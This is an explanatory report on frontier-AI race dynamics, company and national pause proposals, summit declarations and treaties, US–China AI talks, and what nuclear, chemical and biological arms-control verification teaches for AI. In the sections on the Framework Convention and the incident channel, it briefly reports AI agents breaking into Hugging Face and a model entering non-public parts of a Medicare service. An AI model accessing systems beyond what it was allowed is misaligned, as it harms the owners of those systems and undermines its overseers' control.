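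The figure could easily be wrong, because it comes from a single simulation of a process nobody has observed from start to finish. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It also measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its next model, the delay will be worth far more than three days. The estimate doesn't contradict Amodei either, since a company that releases a model six weeks late could lose customers to a close rival even if the delay barely changes when AI becomes dangerous.

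Stronger steps would do more, according to the same group's modelling. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model themselves and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate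 that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would gain about a year.

Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence against the race theory. The company gave up little by the measure that matters for danger, and even a company that cared only about winning would want to guard its weights. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price is a poor guide to what happens if a rival pulls ahead.

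Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has really delayed its work. One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. A rival that can't check whether a delay is real has little reason to slow down in return.

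### Is the race avoidable?

Some critics think developers exaggerate the reward for being first. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants to a market often do better, because they can copy the pioneer and avoid its mistakes. In AI, followers can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill or steal. In the tables, pacing alone would then score better than 0. But this effect doesn't help an American company that fears an American rival, and it helps the United States only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

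Others say the race persists because each developer considers itself the responsible one. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended safety-minded companies that stay in the lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he doubts it will happen and fears that urging careful companies to stop on their own would leave the field to careless ones. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same plan as the nationalist one of beating China, because in both the good side accelerates so that the bad side can't win. Any side can reason this way, and the race continues if they all do.

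Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is describing what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, halving enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the chance of disaster from 52% to 30%. But a company can't halve its rival's enmity by reducing its own. Alexander answers, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He and Buterin disagree mostly about what to do if both fail.

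Amodei believes competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races and pulling its rivals along in both. Recruitment is much more likely to reward a company for a visible precaution that requires little sacrifice than for falling a year behind.

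A more promising idea is for a company to stop first, but temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop training frontier models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Suppose a race has ten rounds, scored as in the first table. Racing throughout scores 10. Pausing first scores nothing in the first round, then 27 over the other nine if the rival also pauses for good, or 9 if both go back to racing. The pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. If pausing first also halved the company's score in each later round of racing, the chance would have to be above 24%.

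Irving himself warns that a conditional pause has a difficulty that an unconditional one doesn't. A company has to decide whether its rivals have really followed, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a clearer trigger. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause related work until safeguards are in place. No developer has to stop alone, but the scheme gives each one a reason to test less thoroughly.

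A government can slow all of its own companies by imposing the same limit on them, but it still has to worry about foreign ones. How long it can keep the limit in place depends on its country's lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years, far longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. Lifland recommends a pause like Irving's at the level of a country, in which the United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as it can without losing to China.

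## What have governments agreed so far?

If the United States did stop and try to negotiate a slowdown, as Lifland recommends, its diplomats would have little to build on. No international agreement now in force limits frontier AI development. Governments have signed several summit declarations and one treaty on AI and human rights, and the United States and China have promised to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents. But no government has agreed to cap training runs, and none of these agreements gives inspectors the right to enter data centers.

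Most of the agreements are declarations, in which governments state what they intend to do without being legally bound to do it. A treaty binds a country under international law, but only after the country ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks, but made no commitments about what anyone could build. The summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with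 several companies that states should help test models before release.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to containment. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds for when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals for the next summit. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign.

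Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. None of the governments' declarations from the four summits contains such a promise. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

The governments never produced their shared thresholds. At the next meeting, France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement that dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and work. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection was broader. Vice President JD Vance wanted to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity",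 according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates. He argued that AI cannot lead to a better future if it is "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", and that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades. He thinks each country should adopt the best technology available and set its own rules. He then announced several programmes to help other countries buy American AI, so the national independence he advocates also suits American exporters.

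The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration anyway, as did China and dozens of other countries. It could do so easily because the declaration is entirely voluntary.

Kratsios warned the delegates against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." The summits partly support his warning. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and at New Delhi, where signing required nothing specific, but China stayed out of the Seoul plan to define unacceptable danger. Still, a government that treats every binding limit as a sacrifice of self-determination can join only symbolic agreements. The United States has accepted binding limits on its own nuclear weapons in exchange for limits on its rival's.

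### A treaty with a gap where frontier AI would be

The only AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is mainly about protecting human rights and democracy. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine have signed since, but China has not.

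Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, respect human rights when they use AI. They must assess the risks and give people a way to challenge decisions. Governments must also address the same risks when other companies use AI, but can choose how. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, oversees implementation but has no inspectors of its own.

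The convention does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption covers almost all frontier AI before release. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI's July test lost the exemption when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that argument would depend on whose rights the test affected, not on how powerful the models were.

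The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In mid-2026 it was still not in force. The United States signed it under President Biden, and Kratsios's speech makes ratification under President Trump look unlikely. This hardly matters for containment, since the convention would not limit training even if every signatory ratified it.

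### The United Nations, Shanghai and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence every year. It is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the verification brief mentioned earlier. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for every member state, and the UN scheduled its first full session for Geneva in July 2026.

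Neither body can make rules, and neither deals with military AI. The General Assembly told the panel to write reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and the Dialogue ends in summaries by its co-chairs. So in 2026 they could produce at most evidence and discussion. That might still help a later treaty, because governments that disagree about the danger will struggle to agree on a limit. The United States opposed even this. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In New Delhi the same month, Kratsios accused the Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

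China has taken the opposite position on the UN. Its foreign ministry said in September that it values the UN's central role and wants a fair system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. As proposed, it would not restrain AI development.

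The United States prefers to choose its partners, and has reached an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a journalist asked about the agreement in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, as 曾 reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

The United States also holds this year's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, and has asked the group not to govern AI. The US Commerce Department instead published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated September 2. Those who join pledge, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training workers for an economy that uses AI. The published version has a blank for the pledging party's name and no list of signatories. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it contains nothing about dangerous capabilities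 or frontier models.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

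Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Of these three meetings, only the second, in Washington in late September, produced AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost the same. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

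The two governments' accounts differ most over what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. The Chinese version says "AI" throughout. Trump's evidence for the agreement was that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest but without going into a definition, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. This could cause trouble if the two governments ever discuss a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense, because they will need a word for it that doesn't also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

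Before and during the Washington summit, both leaders rebuffed calls from the American tech industry to slow AI development. Kratsios wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, was more positive. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

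The third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, is harder to assess because the main American claims about it were spoken. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also used the trip to reject global regulation of AI, warning that it could hold back innovation. He may want a bilateral deal but not a global one, or he may not want much of either.

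China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted this, though it does report that "the two sides agreed" on a plan for the wider relationship.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
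|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", agreed by both leaders | "AI" |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Guardrails | Trump said in Shenzhen that some joint ones were needed | Not in the Shenzhen account |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed on this in Shenzhen | Not in the Shenzhen account |
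| AI under human control | Bessent wanted human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi said both countries should ensure it |
| Slowing development | No commitment | No commitment |

### Humans in military decisions

In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both armies kept that promise, it would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

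But Bessent also gave a second version of the promise, saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. Even the stronger version leaves open what involvement means, since an officer with five seconds to approve each recommendation is involved in some sense.

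*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported in November that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The leaders may have agreed, and China may have chosen not to publicise it. For now, the evidence is one American official's description of a private conversation, and a Chinese general who ignored the understanding would not contradict anything in his government's published account.

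A promise about the use of AI in war would also be very hard to check. An outsider can count missile launchers in satellite images, but cannot see whether a person or a program made the decision to fire. And the promise doesn't restrict the models that either country can build.

### Has the dialogue met?

The two countries appear to have held the dialogue once, shortly before their leaders announced it. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That would explain why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange.

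It is less clear whether the November session took place. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Bessent said in his November speech that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. As of November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of what Bessent said afterwards mentions a session.

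The November exchange may have been the conversation between the leaders themselves. If so, the dialogue on AI so far consists of one item in a round of trade talks and part of a summit that also dealt with Taiwan, drugs and tariffs. A working negotiation would need specialists who meet often enough to argue about definitions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

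### An alarm without a threshold

The incident channel is the most practical measure the United States and China have agreed on. It is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes, the governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Before the Washington summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves open what counts as such a threat. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an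 attack.

The threshold is difficult to set. If it is low, each government would have to tell its main rival about every embarrassing failure, including some that reveal how its systems work. If it is high, the warning might come only after the victim has started planning a response. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests that cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information. That would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out most of what the other side would want to know in a crisis.

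A government can also only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government of Australia, an American ally, did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the service had belonged to China, even a fully staffed hotline would have carried no warning that summer unless OpenAI had first told Washington. For the channel to work, each country would need to make its developers report serious incidents to their own government quickly.

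The channel still has some use. The Washington summit had no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A timely warning could prevent a war, but it would not make either country build its next model more slowly.

### Who is bound, and who checks

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a binding international rule on frontier AI. It applies in all 27 member countries and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them. American and Chinese companies must comply to sell in Europe, but the United States and China have not agreed to the law. It sets conditions for offering a model in Europe and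 does not limit the model's size or capability. The White House's accord with six AI companies, signed in September, is voluntary and involves no other government.

| Agreement | Who signed | What it requires | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperation on understanding AI risks | No | Nobody |
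| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work on shared danger thresholds | No | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Own thresholds, and no model that cannot stay below them | No | Mostly the companies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Cooperation on access, sustainability and work | No | Nobody |
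| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | Voluntary initiatives | No | Nobody |
| Framework Convention, 2024 | The EU, the US, Britain, Japan and others, without China | Protection of human rights when authorities use AI | Only countries that ratify, once in force; not in force in mid-2026 | Member governments, through a conference |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Created by the General Assembly | Yearly reports and discussion | No limits on states | Not applicable |
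| G20 AI Prosperity Compact, 2026 | No signatories listed | Voluntary investment in training workers | No | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The US and China | Talks, and a channel for warnings | A political promise | Nobody |
| US–China understanding on military AI, 2026 | Nobody; Bessent described it after the summit | Human involvement in military decisions | A spoken promise, by the American account | Nobody |

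## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technologies teach?

Most AI agreements signed so far have nobody to check compliance. Older treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on ozone-depleting chemicals, offer decades of experience both with and without inspectors.

### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. The agency mainly tracks uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both metals are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

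Verification starts with each government declaring where its nuclear facilities are and how much material each one holds. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can expose a lie about a single site by visiting it, which is much easier than disproving a false national total.

Inspectors then compare the plant's records with what it holds. If a plant started the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and shipped 300, it should have 400 left. If it has only 392, the missing 8 kilograms are what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. A measuring error of 2% would hide the loss, so inspectors combine several methods. They check many containers quickly and roughly to find any that are empty, and measure a random sample precisely to detect whether a little is missing from many containers. If 10 containers out of 200 are short, testing 41 gives a 90% chance of finding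 at least one, which is roughly the standard the IAEA sets for the most sensitive material. Sampling would also suit AI chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips declared at a data center were missing, 230 random checks would give the same 90% chance of detecting it.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting everything. If a tamper-evident seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody has opened the store, the last count is still valid. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared design. They return every 1, 3 or 12 months, depending on the material, and make some visits at random.

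Baker found no case of a government trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these full safeguards. Governments seeking a bomb instead built secret facilities. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the IAEA learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors also missed secret work in Iran, Libya and Syria. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and wipe surfaces for nuclear particles. Inspectors still rely on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker knows of no secret fuel plant in a country under the protocol, but adds that hardly anyone has tested it.

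The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Its inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, yet North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. Although the inspections had worked, the deal collapsed. Iran cut back its compliance as American sanctions tightened, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of its nuclear sites. The Security Council would be even less help in enforcing an AI treaty, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

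### Americans at a Soviet missile factory

The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. Moscow regarded inspectors as spies, so each side counted the other's missiles by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors in.

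Two arms treaties let inspectors check the facts they needed while the inspected country kept most of its secrets. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The monitors stayed outside the factory, watched the fence and checked anything leaving that was big enough to contain a banned missile, usually by measuring it and occasionally with an X-ray scanner. Under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.

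According to Baker, neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have kept far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The only alleged secret breach of the three treaties with extensive inspections concerned a banned Russian missile. The United States made the accusation 26 years after the 1987 treaty took effect, and later withdrew from it. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The inspection methods had not failed, but Russia no longer wanted the inspectors. Both countries said they would respect the limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

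### A joint experiment before the treaty

In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and did not come from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

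In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but disagreement over verification held up ratification for 16 years. Foreign seismic stations could misjudge the size of a large Soviet test by a factor of two. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

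In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, and both teams measured both explosions with their own equipment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million, well within the usual range for American tests. The final rules allowed both methods. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect in December 1990.

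The experiment was not entirely neutral. On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the two tests had demonstrated the effectiveness of its preferred method (Reagan Library, 1988). Relations had also started to improve before the experiment, so it doesn't fully explain the treaty. But it gave the two sides a way to end a technical dispute that had lasted more than a decade, and scientists from rival weapons laboratories kept working together afterwards. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* traces the idea to an earlier monitoring project by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

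American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to verify a harmless training run in each country. They wouldn't need a treaty first, and they would learn something even if the attempt failed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

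The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Ordinary industry is harder to police because some ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that this definition makes the ban "future proof" because it covers chemicals not yet discovered. Routine inspections are narrower and rely on lists of chemicals.

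The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) keeps strict accounts of declared weapons but relies more on spot checks in the chemical industry. Inspectors look at equipment, read records, interview staff and can send samples to approved laboratories. By June 2014 they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

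The convention provides challenge inspections for secret sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another member country, and the accused government can't refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection, and 31 of its 41 members would have to vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The accused government must provide access but may protect unrelated secrets. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

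No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) gives three reasons for hesitating: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. At the time, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without asking for an inspection. Tucker also warned that inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as a filled shell. A country could make a correct accusation, reveal an intelligence source in the process, and get an ambiguous report that the accused would present as proof of innocence.

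Requesting a challenge inspection is even less attractive when the suspected country has powerful allies. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons in Syria, while Russia protected it in the Security Council. After an attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, long after the first attacks. Members do investigate in gentler ways, such as private consultations and fact-finding missions, but after almost three decades without a challenge inspection, a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

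### Two treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme called Biopreparat that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors, starting in 1989.

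In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that a country could still hide weapons work at sites it did not have to declare, and it worried that inspections would expose business secrets. Negotiators working on AI agreements will recognize both objections.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses this history to argue against signing limits on AI that nobody can check, because some countries would comply while others cheated. This is a good argument against copying the 1972 treaty, but a weaker one against limiting large training runs, which need far more equipment than a germ laboratory. The United States also gave up less under the treaty than the argument implies, because President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 for other reasons.

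The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut and later phased out the production and use of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It did this without international inspectors; governments report how much they produce, import and export. Poorer countries got more time to comply and a fund to help with the costs, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Substitutes soon became available, so cheating could bring some profit but no power over others.

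Violations of the Montreal Protocol could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, and the winner of an AI race could gain far more than an illegal CFC producer. An AI treaty would therefore need much more checking than the Montreal Protocol.

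### Nuclear tools in a data center

Each of the main inspection tools has some counterpart in AI.

| Tool | What it could mean for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A list of chips, data centers and large training runs | A government can leave secret sites off the list |
| Material accounting | Matching chips made and sold with chips installed, stored or scrapped | A chip count doesn't reveal what the chips are computing |
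| Seals and cameras | Checking that nobody has moved or altered the equipment | Unlike stored plutonium, a chip can switch tasks without moving |
| Routine visits | Random checks of serial numbers and records | Developers fear losing trade secrets |
| Challenge inspections | A visit to a suspected secret data center | Someone has to make the accusation, and operators can delete files before inspectors arrive |

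Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and assessed each one's complexity, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. The paper works through three examples, one at each level of feasibility. Krawec rates a database of public information about AI high, because independent researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers, beyond what they already publish, gets a medium rating. A compulsory, confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data center gets a low rating, because no international body has the authority to demand one.

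These ratings describe what people could do soon, not how well it would detect cheating. The public database is easy to start because it needs nobody's consent, but for the same reason it would probably miss a well-hidden project. The inventory would reveal much more, and a treaty could create the authority it lacks.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. Parties to larger treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by rival governments. A deal between only the United States and China could therefore rely on each country's own inspectors, as at Votkinsk, while a wider treaty would probably need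 its own inspection agency.

For a wider treaty, they propose a new organisation run like the OPCW but with monitoring modelled on the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty has never taken effect, but its worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The new organisation would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as voluntary company reports. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and follow up anomalies or requests from governments. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

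The automatic trigger is the best idea in the proposal because it addresses the reason nobody requests challenge inspections. But governments would still have to negotiate what sets it off, and a powerful country could insist on a threshold it never expects to reach. The comparison with the test-ban network is also too favorable. That network can detect the shaking from a nuclear explosion without the cooperation of the country responsible, but much of the proposed AI data would come from the governments and companies under suspicion.

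### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI development is mostly commercial. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous as well as look for a banned object. Inspectors would also be hard to hire, because those at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

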